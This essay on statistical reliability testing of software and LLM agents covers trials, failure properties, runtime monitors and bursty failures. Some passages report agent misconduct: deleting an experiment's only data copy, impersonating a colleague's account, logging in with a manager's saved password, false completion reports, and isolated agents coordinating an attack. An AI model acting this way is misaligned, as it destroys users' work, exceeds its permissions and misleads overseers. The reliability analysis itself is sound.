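### The counter that overflows

The 2015 paper started an argument on a mailing list for safety engineers, where Littlewood wrote that the uncertainty lies in a program's future inputs, and that Bernoulli and Poisson models are plausible for many systems but clearly not for all. Tudor replied in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015) that a program either works in its context of use or does not, and that a messy world does not make its execution random. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) presents this objection through a set of examples.

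One example of a program with memory adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on every call. The counter can hold numbers up to 65,535, so the first 65,535 calls succeed. On call 65,536 the counter wraps round to zero and the program gives a wrong output. Somebody who had watched only the successful calls would have been very confident in the program just before it failed.

Ladkin replies that Daniels and Tudor never say what a trial is. He uses a similar example, a one-byte counter that may start at 0 or at 255, to show a trial that is not a Bernoulli trial. He adds that programmers clear memory before a computation so that earlier computations cannot affect it.

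The reply is correct, but it leaves open what the counter does to a reliability figure once the resets are in place. To see this, suppose that the counter starts from zero after each reset, and that every call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the last one in its session. The number of calls $N$ then has a geometric distribution with mean 10,000. (These figures are invented.) A session fails if it reaches call 65,536:

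$$P(N \geq 65{,}536) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{65{,}535} \approx 0.0014$$

About 0.14% of sessions fail, or one in 702, and each session has this same probability whatever happened in earlier sessions. The chance that a single call fails depends on its place in the session. It is 0 for each of the first 65,535 calls and 1 for the next. Dividing failures by calls gives a long-run rate of about one failure in 7 million calls, but this rate applies only to a call picked at random from the complete log without knowing its place in its session.

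If each session counts as one trial, Daniels and Tudor's 65,535 successful calls are less than one complete trial. A tester who ran 3,000 complete sessions would make about 30 million calls and have only a 1.4% chance of missing the fault.

The counter does more damage to the premise of independent sequences, because the probability of failure depends heavily on how long sessions last:

| Mean calls per session | Sessions that reach call 65,536 |
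|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 493,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 702 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 26 |
| 40,000 | 1 in 5 |

If an operator restarts the program half as often, its sessions may become twice as long. If the mean length rises from 10,000 calls to 20,000, more than 26 times as many sessions fail, with no change to the software. Test results from before the new schedule would no longer be valid.

Daniels and Tudor point out that if one call halts the processor or enters an endless loop, every later call fails until somebody resets the program. Counting by session treats all these failures as one failed session. But a session that never ends has no outcome, and Ladkin notes that a trial must have an end. The tester therefore needs to set a time limit and count any session still unfinished by then as a failure.

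### The leap day

In another of Daniels and Tudor's examples, a program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. They say its users would have had "a high degree of confidence" in it before that failure.

Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program. Every future date is outside the range in which anyone has observed the program, so the record gives no basis for confidence about how it will behave on those dates.

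The statistics support a weaker claim here than Daniels and Tudor suggest. Under a Poisson model, 35,040 hours (four years) without a failure give 95% confidence only that the program fails less often than about once every 11,680 hours, or 16 months. One failure after four years is consistent with that bound.

Ladkin's answer, on the other hand, rules out too much. Every date is new when it arrives, so if new dates blocked the inference, nobody could learn anything about a clock-reading program by running it. In a footnote, he suggests separating the part of the program that depends on the date, checking that part by analysis, and evaluating the rest statistically, but he warns that the separation may not succeed.

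A tester can also set the clock and draw dates at random from the program's planned years of service. If each session lasts a day, one date in 1,461 is a 29 February, and a test of 3,000 sessions would miss it about 13% of the time. Testing the date directly, as part of a list of special cases, would be more sensible. In service, all copies of the program also reach 29 February together, so their failures are not independent.

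Some inputs are harder to spot than the date. Ladkin retells an experiment in which a ship sailed through part of the North Sea where somebody was jamming GPS. The ship's radar stopped working. Its manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to take its timing from GPS. An unnoticed input like this biases a reliability estimate if it stays constant throughout the test and changes later, but not if it varies in the test as it does in service. For an agent, such an input might be how a search engine it uses ranks results.

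### A million copies for one hour

Daniels and Tudor object that the statistics treat a million copies of a program running for an hour each as equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. In their view, the million short runs are no evidence of whether the program will survive a second hour.

Ladkin puts this in terms of trials by comparing a million trials on one copy with one trial on each of a million copies. He considers these the same or very nearly the same Bernoulli process, and says that Daniels and Tudor give no argument for a difference.

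Suppose that the counter program receives 10,000 calls an hour and nobody resets it. One copy fails after about six and a half hours, but a million copies running for one hour each make ten billion calls without a failure. The objection is therefore sound if one counts hours, while Ladkin's reply is sound if each trial runs from one reset to the next, because it then doesn't matter which copy runs the trial. But an hour's run is not a complete trial if sessions in service last longer than an hour.

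So test sessions must be as long as real ones. When a failure rate changes over time, Strigini and Littlewood likewise ask for every run to be long enough for the change to show. Alternatively, they say, the tester can represent whatever causes the change as an explicit input. With the counter, that would mean starting some sessions at 65,000. If a shop restarts its agent once a month, one-hour test sessions from a clean start leave out nearly everything that can build up during the month.

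The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor call the Bernoulli model "fundamentally flawed", but they accept that it might suit a software interlock that keeps no state. Ladkin agrees with them that nobody should take numbers from the IEC 61508 table without first checking the conditions. They disagree about how often real software can be divided into suitable trials, and neither paper gives figures for this. Ladkin thinks it is very often possible, while Daniels and Tudor think the assumption of a constant probability is unwarranted in most cases.

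Giving up on statistics also has a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have run for decades without a software failure. The software predates IEC 61508, so the standard nominally requires the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. The rewrite would replace software that has a long record with software that has almost none. Daniels and Tudor would rely on mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, backed by testing. Such a proof isn't possible for a language model, because nobody can currently write a full specification for one.

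### Memory that survives the boot

Ladkin and Littlewood report a colleague's story about Linux that suggests restarting a computer may not fully reset it. When Linux boots, it leaves part of its working memory uncleared because the random-number generator uses the contents as a seed. Someone reportedly noticed this and wrote code to set the memory to zero, after which the generator and some important functions that relied on it stopped working properly. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that a run from boot to shutdown cannot count as a run of a renewal process, since something remains from the previous run. In the later version, Ladkin adds that there are plausible ways to fix this but does not say what they are.

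The premise of a defined start can be relaxed, because the argument only requires the starting state to be independent of earlier sessions. Identical starting states are the simplest way to achieve that. If the leftover memory varies unpredictably from one boot to the next and the generator scrambles it well, each session effectively starts with a random draw, and the sessions can still form a Bernoulli process. They would not if another part of the system read the same memory as data, because an error from one session could then carry over into the next.

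Making starting states too similar can also cause problems. If a tester launches 1,000 copies of an agent from one saved image of a machine, they may all begin with the same random seed. The test then covers 1,000 sessions but only one seed, so any failure that depends on the seed will appear in every session or in none.

### Logs in which nothing repeats

Ladkin and Littlewood also consider a client who wants to use an existing operating system for a safety function that must fail less than once in 10 million hours. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, more than three times the 30 million that Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires for 95% confidence.

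If a trial runs from boot to shutdown, the client has far fewer trials than hours. With 30 days between boots, 100 million hours make about 139,000 trials. Ladkin and Littlewood object that each trial's input is everything the system received between boot and shutdown, including the timing, and that any such sequence is very unlikely to have occurred twice. The logs contain a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, each of them once. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the numbers are valid only if future use has an identical distribution of inputs. They take this to mean that exactly these sequences must occur again, and they cannot see how anyone could show that.

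Their last step confuses a sample with the distribution it came from. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters learns something about millions of others. The inference requires future sequences to come from the same distribution as the logged ones, but no particular sequence has to recur. Strigini and Littlewood define statistical testing as testing with cases that arise with the same probabilities as in actual use. Ladkin and Littlewood's own definition of the pfd also relies on random draws from a distribution.

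Requiring future sequences to repeat the logged ones would also make the statistics pointless. If a deterministic program had handled every logged sequence correctly and would only see those sequences again, it could never fail, and nobody would need a confidence level. The calculation is useful because the next sequence will probably be new.

When sequences don't repeat, it is harder to check that the distribution has stayed the same. If there were only ten possible inputs, the client could count how often each occurs in the logs and in the new application, but counts are useless for 139,000 sequences that each occur once. The client has to argue that the sequences arise in the same way, for instance from the same kind of plant, hardware and workload. The client can also compare summary features such as the mix of calls, memory load and session length, which should be included for the reason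 the counter illustrates.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops performing its critical function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maintainers leave maintenance sessions out of their logs because the sessions seem irrelevant to normal use. A client's new application occasionally produces that combination, and the software fails each time. The distribution of inputs in the logs matched the new application's in every other respect, so Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not merely similar.

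One can put a number on how much a difference matters. If the new distribution comes from moving a total probability of $\delta$ from some sequences to others, then

$$|p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}| \leq \delta$$

If the combination occurs in one session in 1,000, the failure probability rises by at most 0.001. That increase may be acceptable to a client who needs a failure probability below 0.01, but not to one who needs it below 0.0001. The requirement for identical distributions is therefore reasonable for very reliable systems but stricter than necessary for an agent that fails on 2% of its tasks.

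### What survives when the refund agent resets

Suppose the shop clears the refund agent's conversation every night and treats each day as one session. The agent handles 200 requests a day. As before, one request in 50 repeats an earlier one, and the agent has no note for one refund in 25. Assume also customers who write again do so three days later.

Treating each day as one trial assumes that the agent starts from a defined state and that nothing from before the reset affects it. Neither is true here, because the agent's stored notes survive the nightly reset and differ from day to day. Whether it pays order 17 twice on Thursday depends on whether the payment service was slow on Monday, three resets earlier. A tester might run 1,000 one-day sessions, each with empty notes and no past refunds, and would see no double payments, because repeat requests never arrive on the same day as the original.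 In real use, the agent gets about four repeat requests a day, each with a 1 in 25 chance of a missing note, so about 15% of days will include a double payment.

An engineer might respond by deleting the notes every night as well. The agent would then start each morning in the same state, but the shop's account would still contain the earlier refunds. All four repeats a day would lead to double payments, up from about one every six days. The assumption of a defined start applies to the account as well as the agent. A tester can restore a simulated account between trials, but the shop cannot take back real payments each night.

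The customers also remember what happened before the reset. A customer makes Thursday's request only because of Monday's, so the sequences would not be independent even if the shop could restore everything else. Strigini and Littlewood's proviso excludes this case. Such dependence is less of a problem for a reactor protection system, because the demands on it are usually far apart in time.

The shop could avoid some of these problems by treating each order as one trial. The trial would begin when a customer buys something and end when the shop stops accepting refund requests for that order, with no technical reset at either point. Order 17 starts with no refund and no note, and Monday's and Thursday's messages fall in the same trial. This division works only if what the agent stores about one order has no effect on another. A note such as "customers get annoyed when I check for earlier refunds"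 would violate that condition because it would affect how the agent handles other orders.

Suppose the tester restores the conversation, the notes and the account before every session, but the company supplying the language model replaces it without announcing the change. The sequences may still be independent, but $f$ is now a different function, so the probability of failure may differ before and after the change. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change, unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. If 2,000 sessions ran without a failure before the update and 1,000 after it, only the 1,000 count for the new model. The tester can then be 95% confident that its failure probability is below 0.003, whereas counting all 3,000 would have lowered that bound to 0.001.

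Ladkin and Littlewood let testers leave out sessions that began in the wrong state, but only if they can recognise every one. With an unannounced update, a tester does not know where the old sessions end. (A supplier that randomly assigned each session to one of two models, in fixed proportions, would do less harm. The choice of model would be one more random draw, and the sessions would share an average failure probability until the proportions changed.)

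Detection is also incomplete when the evidence of a failure lies before the reset. An oracle that reads only Thursday's messages, for example, would miss such a failure. If the oracle detects only half of the failed sessions, 3,000 sessions without a recorded failure support a claim that the failure probability is at most 0.002, rather than the 0.001 they would support with complete detection.

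## When a sequence of interactions counts as a failure

After setting the boundaries of a trial, a tester needs a rule for deciding whether the trial failed. The same £40 payment can be correct on Monday and wrong on Thursday, depending on what happened before it, so the tester has to apply the rule to the whole history.

Let $R$ be the set of all acceptable histories. In the formula for the pfd, $f(h)$ is 0 if the history $h$ is in $R$ and 1 otherwise.

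Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define a property of ordinary programs as a set of executions. A program satisfies the property if all its possible executions belong to the set. They treat every execution as infinite, so if a program stops, they repeat its last state forever.

This rule determines whether the history counts as a failure, but not when the failure happened. The shop may also need to know the time, for instance to find out which version of the agent was responsible.

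### Four ways to fail a refund

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) specifies a task by its goal, the rules that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and a budget. The agent completes the task if the final state meets the goal. Completion is policy-compliant only if the agent also took no unauthorised action and broke no rule.

Suppose a shop owes a customer £40 and the agent refunds only £14. The agent can still send the missing £26, so the underpayment becomes a failure only if the trial ends before the agent does so.

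The agent can also take a forbidden step. If it sends a customer somebody else's address, nothing it does later will make the history acceptable. The same is true of a second £40 payment if the shop's rule is never to pay twice. Alpern and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a safety property, although it need not concern danger. Serving requests in order of arrival is one of their examples. Write $h_i$ for the first $i$ steps of a history and $h_i g$ for those steps followed by a continuation $g$. Then $R$ is a safety property if

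$$h \notin R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } h_i g \notin R \text{ for every } g$$

In other words, every unacceptable history contains a point after which no continuation can rescue it.

Sometimes a required result never comes, as when a customer asks for a refund and the agent keeps replying that it is looking into the matter. A requirement that something good eventually happens is a liveness property. Formally, every finite history $a$ has some continuation $g$ with $ag \in R$, so no finite log can prove a violation. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. If the task only required the agent to get the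 code eventually, the log would not prove a failure, because an answer could still have come on the next turn.

A deadline solves this problem. If the shop promises an answer within five days and none comes in that time, the promise is broken whatever the agent does later. The deadline makes the requirement a safety property, so a finite test can show that the agent violated it. But the deadline has to reflect what customers need. A tester who stops after one day because the testing budget has run out knows only that no answer came that day. When estimating time to failure, Wang and colleagues would treat this as an incomplete observation.

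Finally, steps that are each allowed on their own can together exceed a limit. Suppose the agent may refund up to £50 at a time but no more than £100 per customer per month. Three £40 refunds to one customer in a month each stay within the first limit but together exceed the second. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, give a similar example of purchases that are each valid but together exceed the user's budget. A spending limit is a safety property, because the third refund is forbidden given the earlier two. With a target for an average, the agent can fall behind and still meet it. If the shop wants the agent to answer 95% of each month's messages within an hour, an agent at 92% halfway through the month can still catch up.

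Many requirements mix safety and liveness. "Refund the order exactly once" combines "never pay more than once" with "eventually pay at least once". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part contains every history that could, at each point, still have continued to an acceptable one. The liveness part contains the acceptable histories and every history outside the safety part. Only acceptable histories belong to both. The second part is a liveness property because every finite history has some continuation in it. If the finite history can still become acceptable, that acceptable continuation is in the liveness part. If it can't, all its continuations are outside the safety part and so are in the liveness part.

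Testers need to check that the agent takes the required steps as well as avoiding the forbidden ones. If they check only for forbidden steps, such as paying someone twice, an agent that never makes any payments would get a perfect score.

### Requirements with a history and systems with a memory

Whether a requirement depends on earlier events is a separate matter from whether the system does:

| | The requirement ignores earlier events | The requirement depends on earlier events |
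|---|---|---|
| **The system keeps nothing** | A currency converter gets a sum wrong. The message is enough to reproduce the failure, and the message and reply are enough to recognise it. | An agent without notes refunds order 17 twice. The message is enough to reproduce the payment, but only the history shows that it was wrong. |
| **The system keeps state** | An agent leaves the tax off an invoice because of a note about an earlier customer. The message and reply are enough to recognise the failure, but reproducing it takes the note. | An agent with a missing note refunds order 17 twice. Both reproducing and recognising the failure take the history. |

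An agent without memory may be unable to meet a history-dependent requirement, however good its model is. Suppose the refund agent has no notes and can't look at the shop's account. Let $a$ be the probability that it pays when it reads a refund request. It cannot tell a first request from a repeat, so $a$ is the same for both. If every first request qualifies and one request in 50 is a repeat, then

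$$\text{pfd} = 0.98(1-a) + 0.02a$$

The agent reaches the lowest possible value, 0.02, by always paying. That is 25 times the pfd of the agent that keeps notes and loses one in 25, which is 0.0008.

An agent with memory has the same difficulty when it cannot observe the event that matters. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies requests that time out. The service may never have received the request, or it may still be processing it, and in either case the agent finds nothing when it checks the records. An agent that always finishes the job after a lost request must eventually resend it. Because it cannot tell the two cases apart, it will also resend a slow request, and if the original is slow enough, both will go through. Li proves that checking before retrying cannot prevent this without a known limit on the delay.

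In Li's tests on simulated services, the strongest models repeated an action in 56% of the episodes where the original request was still in progress. An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. When every request that changed something could carry such a key, the duplicate rate across Li's tests fell from 28% to 4%. A shop could therefore prevent most of these failures by changing the payment service, without changing the agent.

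The oracle needs access to every part of the history that the requirement refers to. Li's grader reads a ledger of everything the services did. It also lets unfinished requests complete before grading, because a duplicate could otherwise arrive after the trial ends. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the ledger, because the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

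Even when the whole run is on record, the verdict can depend on how the log records the timing of events. In an example from Barke and Murali, a rule forbids agents to take control of a resource twice without a release in between. An agent might take control of a file and then hand the work to a helper, which also takes control of the file. The same run passes if the log places the first agent's release before the helper starts, and fails if the log places it after the helper finishes. For refunds with a five-day deadline, the shop would have to decide whether a payment happens when the agent sends it or when the bank completes it.

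### Checking a history as it grows

Barke and Murali propose a monitor that checks each action against everything earlier in the run. In their example, an agent tries to refund order 4821. The order exists and the customer has logged in, but an earlier step showed that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

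Safety properties suit such a monitor because each violation happens at a definite step. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, describe the checker as an automaton, a simple machine that reads a history one state at a time and moves between its own internal states. If it has no permitted move, the history has broken the property. For "never pay twice", the automaton needs only two internal states per order, unpaid and paid, and not the text of any conversation. The first payment for an order moves it from unpaid to paid, and it has no permitted move for a second.

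The monitor needs a reliable record, though. If it relied on the refund agent's notes instead of the shop's account, it would let Thursday's payment through. It will also miss harm that its rules don't cover. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then replies. This doesn't break a rule about reading and replying. They suggest forbidding everything the rules don't expressly allow, which would catch the leak if the log records it. Their paper is an essay without experiments, so it gives no figures for how often such a monitor would block a correct action.

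A blocked payment counts as a failure only for some purposes. If the shop always runs the agent with the monitor, no wrong payment goes out, so the attempt is an error but not a failure. If another shop plans to use the agent without the monitor, it should count the attempt as a failure.

### Errors that the agent repairs

Suppose the refund agent writes "£400" in a note and corrects it to "£40" before using it. This is a repaired error, not a failure, because the agent's service always met the shop's requirements. It is harder to classify the case where an agent pays £40 twice and takes the second payment back an hour later.

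Li counts this as a duplicate, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". Li's grader records how often each required effect happened and how often it still stands at the end. After the reversed payment these counts are 2 and 1, so the agent has succeeded at the task but has not acted exactly once. Reporting both results seems right, because the shop got its money back but the customer may already have spent it.

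Barke and Murali separate violations that an agent can recover from, such as skipping a confirmation, from points of no return, such as sending an email. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, an agent cannot recover from violating a safety property, so a recoverable violation must be a step that the overall requirement tolerates. For example, skipping an account check is an error that may do no harm if the shop requires the check only to prevent double payments, but it is already a failure if an auditor requires the check for its own sake.

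Agents repair their errors often enough to affect the figures. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. They count a step as an error if the agent commits to a thought or action that is wrong given the evidence it has at the time and that leads away from any solution. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained an error. So for every 100 runs that failed after an error, about 44 succeeded despite one.

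Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much repair can matter. A run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs anything, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that differences in repair can lead to very different failure rates between agents that make errors equally often.

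### Right answers by a forbidden route

In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of weeks of computation from a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the build, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

The benchmark's requirement covered only the final result. Wang and colleagues' stricter standard of policy-compliant completion can count such a run as a failure, but only if the specification protects the experiment or omits the deletion from its list of permitted actions. Someone has to write this down before the test, or the tester may fail an agent merely for taking an unusual route.

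Suppose the refund agent cannot find order 17, logs in with a manager's saved password, finds the order and pays the correct £40. If the shop forbids such logins, the history became unacceptable when the agent logged in, and the correct payment does not make it acceptable. The shop could report two figures, one for refunds with the right result and one for refunds that also followed the rules. If it reported only the first, using the password would not count against the agent.

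### A false note on Monday and a wrong payment on Friday

On Monday a customer asks an AI agent what would happen if a parcel arrived damaged. The agent misunderstands and writes the note "order 23 arrived damaged, refund £60 on request". On Friday the customer, whose parcel was fine and whose return period has ended, asks for a refund anyway. The agent reads its note and pays.

Avižienis and colleagues would call the note an error and the payment the failure. But an engineer would trace the cause to Monday, and a manager might say that the agent was unreliable all week. The choice of date affects the failure rate. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 requests in 100 days and writes 20 false notes, each on a different day. Five of the notes each lead to one wrong payment four days later, and these five episodes do not overlap.

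| What counts as the failure | Number | Share of 20,000 requests | Days affected, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing any false note | 20 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Writing a false note that leads to a wrong payment | 5 | 0.025% | 5 |
| Making the wrong payment | 5 | 0.025% | 5 |
| The whole interval from note to payment | 5 | Not a count of requests | 25 |

Counting every false note includes 15 that harmed nobody. Counting only the harmful ones gives the same total as counting payments, but the shop gets the figure late. On day 100, nobody knows which of the notes from the last four days will lead to a payment, so the most recent failure rate tends to look too low.

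Counting the whole interval as the failure measures how long the agent was in a bad state, which helps with some decisions. For example, if errors typically go unnoticed for four days, comparing the notes with the shop's records every night gives several chances to catch them. But the figure would be misleading as a failure rate, because the agent handled nearly all the requests on those 25 days correctly.

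The date of the failure also determines which version of the agent is blamed. If the shop installs a new model on Wednesday and the failure is dated to Friday, the new model is blamed for a note that the old one wrote.

The best default is to date the failure to the payment and to record the note as its origin. The payment is when the customer received the wrong service, and the shop can find it in its accounts without settling what caused it. (One false note can also lead to several wrong payments, which makes counting harder still.)

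### How early the errors enter

Tracing a failure back to its origin takes judgement. Wang and colleagues tried to trace the failures in 95 runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Who&When, a public collection in which people had already labelled the decisive mistake, supplied 88 of the runs. The language model Claude read each run in full and filled in a record with 38 fields, mainly to identify the earliest fault that led to the final failure.

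In the Who&When runs, this origin typically lay 18% of the way through, and the wrong result appeared after a further 67% of the run. Claude chose the same step as the human labels in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier choices are not necessarily mistakes, because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while the study looked for the first departure that led to it. In many of the 37 runs, the step that people had labelled acted on a wrong assumption that was already in a plan.

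The exact figures may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well Claude's records agree with those of human annotators using the same instructions. When Rahman and colleagues asked six strong language models to find the first mistake in a run, the best succeeded in 27% of programming runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Many of the Who&When runs are shorter, which may make the task easier.

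Wang and colleagues most emphasise that something in the log contradicted the error before the failure in 72% of the failed runs. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or their surrounding software responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response completely removed the wrong state.

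That last finding is less surprising because the study includes only failed runs. If an agent had removed the wrong state in time, its run might well have succeeded and been excluded. Claude was also instructed to record a fault whose consequences reached the failure, which largely rules out fully repaired faults. The study therefore cannot show how often agents repair their errors. It also provides little evidence about payments, since almost none of the runs changed anything in an outside system.

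A search of the raw logs, which does not depend on Claude's judgement, showed that a content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 Who&When runs of one system. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. Human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25. A user who receives such an answer has seen the system fail, but a tester who wants to compare models should count these runs separately.

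### Failures that only a comparison can show

Some failures appear only when histories are compared. Suppose the shop lets the agent use its discretion when customers return goods a day late. Two customers return the same item a day late, and their records differ only in that one chatted with the agent about football last month. The agent refunds one and refuses the other. Either decision would have been acceptable alone, but the shop does not want the football chat to affect who gets a refund.

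A requirement that compares histories is called a hyperproperty. Barke and Murali include one in their list of possible specifications for agents, which says that an agent's output should not depend on material from a source marked as possible junk. They did not find this requirement in the work they surveyed, but consider it a natural extension of that work.

Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories that differ only in an irrelevant exchange, and let $u$ be the request that follows. The requirement is

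$$P(a \mid h, u) = P(a \mid h', u) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

This is close to the condition under which a tester can replace one history with another, but here the shop requires the condition to hold. No set $R$ of acceptable histories can express this requirement, because both customers' histories belong in $R$ and removing either would forbid a decision that the shop allows. The failure is a property of the pair, so $f(h)$ is undefined for a single history.

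One refund and one refusal do not prove that the agent broke the requirement, because the model's choices are partly random. The tester has to compare how often the agent approves the refund after each history. If the true rates are 90% and 85%, the tester needs about 680 runs with each history for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Somebody also has to decide which differences in past interactions are irrelevant. A chat about football should not affect a refund, but an earlier complaint about a damaged parcel may be a good reason to treat a customer differently. The shop's logs aren't enough to determine whether the football chat affected a refund, because they contain only one version of each customer's past. If football fans get fewer refunds, the reason may be that they return different goods. To find out, a tester has to run the same request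 from two starting states that differ only in the football chat.

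## Counting failures when one run affects the next

Once every run has a verdict, a tester can count the failures and divide by the number of runs. A run here is one trial, such as the refund agent's handling of one request. The usual formulas for turning this count into a reliability claim assume that the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next:

$$P(\text{run } i \text{ fails} \mid \text{run } i-1 \text{ failed}) = P(\text{run } i \text{ fails})$$

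If the left side is larger, failures tend to come in bursts (unbroken series of failed runs). Two systems can then fail equally often but have very different chances of passing a test or getting through a week without a failure.

### Why failures come in bursts

A failure can leave behind corrupted state that causes the next one. Suppose a payment times out and the refund agent writes the note "payment service is down". The service recovers within a minute, but the agent reads its note and tells every later customer to wait. Strigini and Littlewood list this kind of corrupted state among the reasons runs are not independent. They add that the first failure may only be a sign that the state was already wrong.

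Overload is another reason on their list. A computer that fails because it is overloaded will probably still be overloaded a moment later.

Bursts of failures also happen in programs that keep no memory of past runs. Suppose a control program gives wrong commands whenever a boiler is between 80 and 85 degrees, and the boiler warms by a tenth of a degree per cycle. The program will fail about 50 times in a row as the temperature crosses this range. Strigini and Littlewood call a connected set of failing inputs a failure region. Even when failing inputs don't form a single region, they tend to be more common in situations that the programmers found difficult, so one failure makes it more likely that the next input is difficult too.

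Similar requests to an agent often arrive together, although its inputs don't change as smoothly as a temperature. Strigini and Littlewood discuss a telephone switch that has the same problem. An event in one area brings many calls to that area, and one call often prompts another. A shop whose sale ends on Sunday can expect many questions on Monday about the same discount.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill point out in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent* that testers often group test cases by function and run related tests after a failure to find its cause. These practices may make failures cluster in testing even if they would not cluster in service.

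Running agents in separate environments does not guarantee that their outcomes are independent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack through a shared message board.

### Carry-over and recurring weaknesses

Failures can repeat because of carry-over or because of a recurring weakness, and the two are easy to confuse. In carry-over, one run changes what the system retains, which makes a later run more likely to fail. A system with a recurring weakness fails on a certain kind of input whatever happened in earlier runs. For example, if the refund agent misreads prices in Danish kroner, it will make the same mistake with every Danish customer, even if someone wipes its memory after each request.

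A tester can tell the two apart by changing one thing at a time:

| What is wrong | Do failures come in bursts? | Effect of a full reset before every request | Effect of shuffling the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a failed payment, the agent notes that the payment service is down | Yes | The bursts disappear, leaving isolated failures | The bursts remain |
| The agent misreads kroner, and Danish customers all write after a sale | Yes | None | The failures spread out, but there are just as many |
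| The agent misreads kroner, and Danish customers write at random times | No | None | None |

Failures can look alike or occur close together without one run having affected the next. Failures involving kroner, for example, all look alike, and they also come in bursts after a sale. Resetting the system between runs is a better way to check for carry-over, provided the reset clears the state in question.

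Overload can come from a backlog of earlier requests or from customers who are still sending requests too fast. Restarting the computer may clear the backlog, but it won't slow the incoming requests.

### What 300 successes are worth

Suppose the refund agent fails with probability 0.001 on a request that follows a success. After a failure, its false note raises the probability of failing to 0.9. On each request during a burst, the agent has a 0.1 probability of retrying the payment service, finding that it works and deleting the note.

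Bursts then last ten requests on average, and an average of 1,000 successes separates one burst from the next. So about ten requests in every 1,010 fail. With $a$ for the probability of failure after a success and $b$ for the probability of failure after a failure, the overall share of failures is

$$\theta = \frac{a}{a + 1 - b} = \frac{0.001}{0.101} \approx 0.0099$$

A tester now watches 300 requests, starting at a random moment. They all succeed if the first one does and each of the other 299 follows a success with another success:

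$$(1-\theta)(1-a)^{299} \approx 0.73$$

If requests failed independently and equally often, the probability would be

$$(1-\theta)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A tester who assumes independence will treat 300 successes as strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because a system with that rate would get through all 300 requests without a failure only one time in 20. The refund agent does fail at that rate, but because its failures come in bursts, it would pass the same test nearly three times in four. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 requests, ten times as many, because bursts are ten times rarer than individual failures.

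Assuming independence leads to the opposite mistake when someone uses the correct failure rate to predict how often a week will pass without failures. After a success, the chance that the next 1,000 requests all succeed is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37, but the independent calculation gives 0.00005. A shop that handles 200 requests a day and relies on that calculation would expect a five-day week without failures about once in 400 years, although more than one week in three has none.

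Strigini and Littlewood describe both mistakes. When outcomes depend on each other in the test, estimates of the failure probability per run are optimistic. When they depend on each other in service, predictions of failure-free operation are pessimistic if they start from the correct failure probability and assume independence. If both happen, the final prediction may err in either direction. In the refund example, the probability that the next 1,000 requests all succeed is about 37%. However, 73% of tests with 300 requests show no failures, and a tester who then took the failure rate to be zero would predict certain success. If the test instead includes one burst of ten failures, the estimated failure rate is 3.3%, and 1,000 successes in a row look practically impossible.

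Averaged over many short tests, the measured failure rate is correct. But most of these tests miss every burst of failures and so give an optimistic result, while a few catch a burst and greatly overestimate the rate. If a shop releases only agents that pass without a failure, it will be relying on the tests that underestimated the rate.

Longer tests help, but more slowly than their size suggests. The correlation between the outcomes of successive requests is $\rho = b - a = 0.899$. Over a long series, this multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by

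$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} \approx 18.8$$

So 10,000 requests in sequence fix the failure rate about as precisely as 530 independent ones.

For programs that testers can't easily restart between runs, Strigini and Littlewood suggest counting only runs that are far apart. In the example, the correlation between two requests is multiplied by 0.899 for each place separating them, so requests 43 places apart have a correlation of about 0.01. Counting one request in 43 makes the formulas that assume independence nearly correct, but it discards most of the results.

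### Measuring dependence

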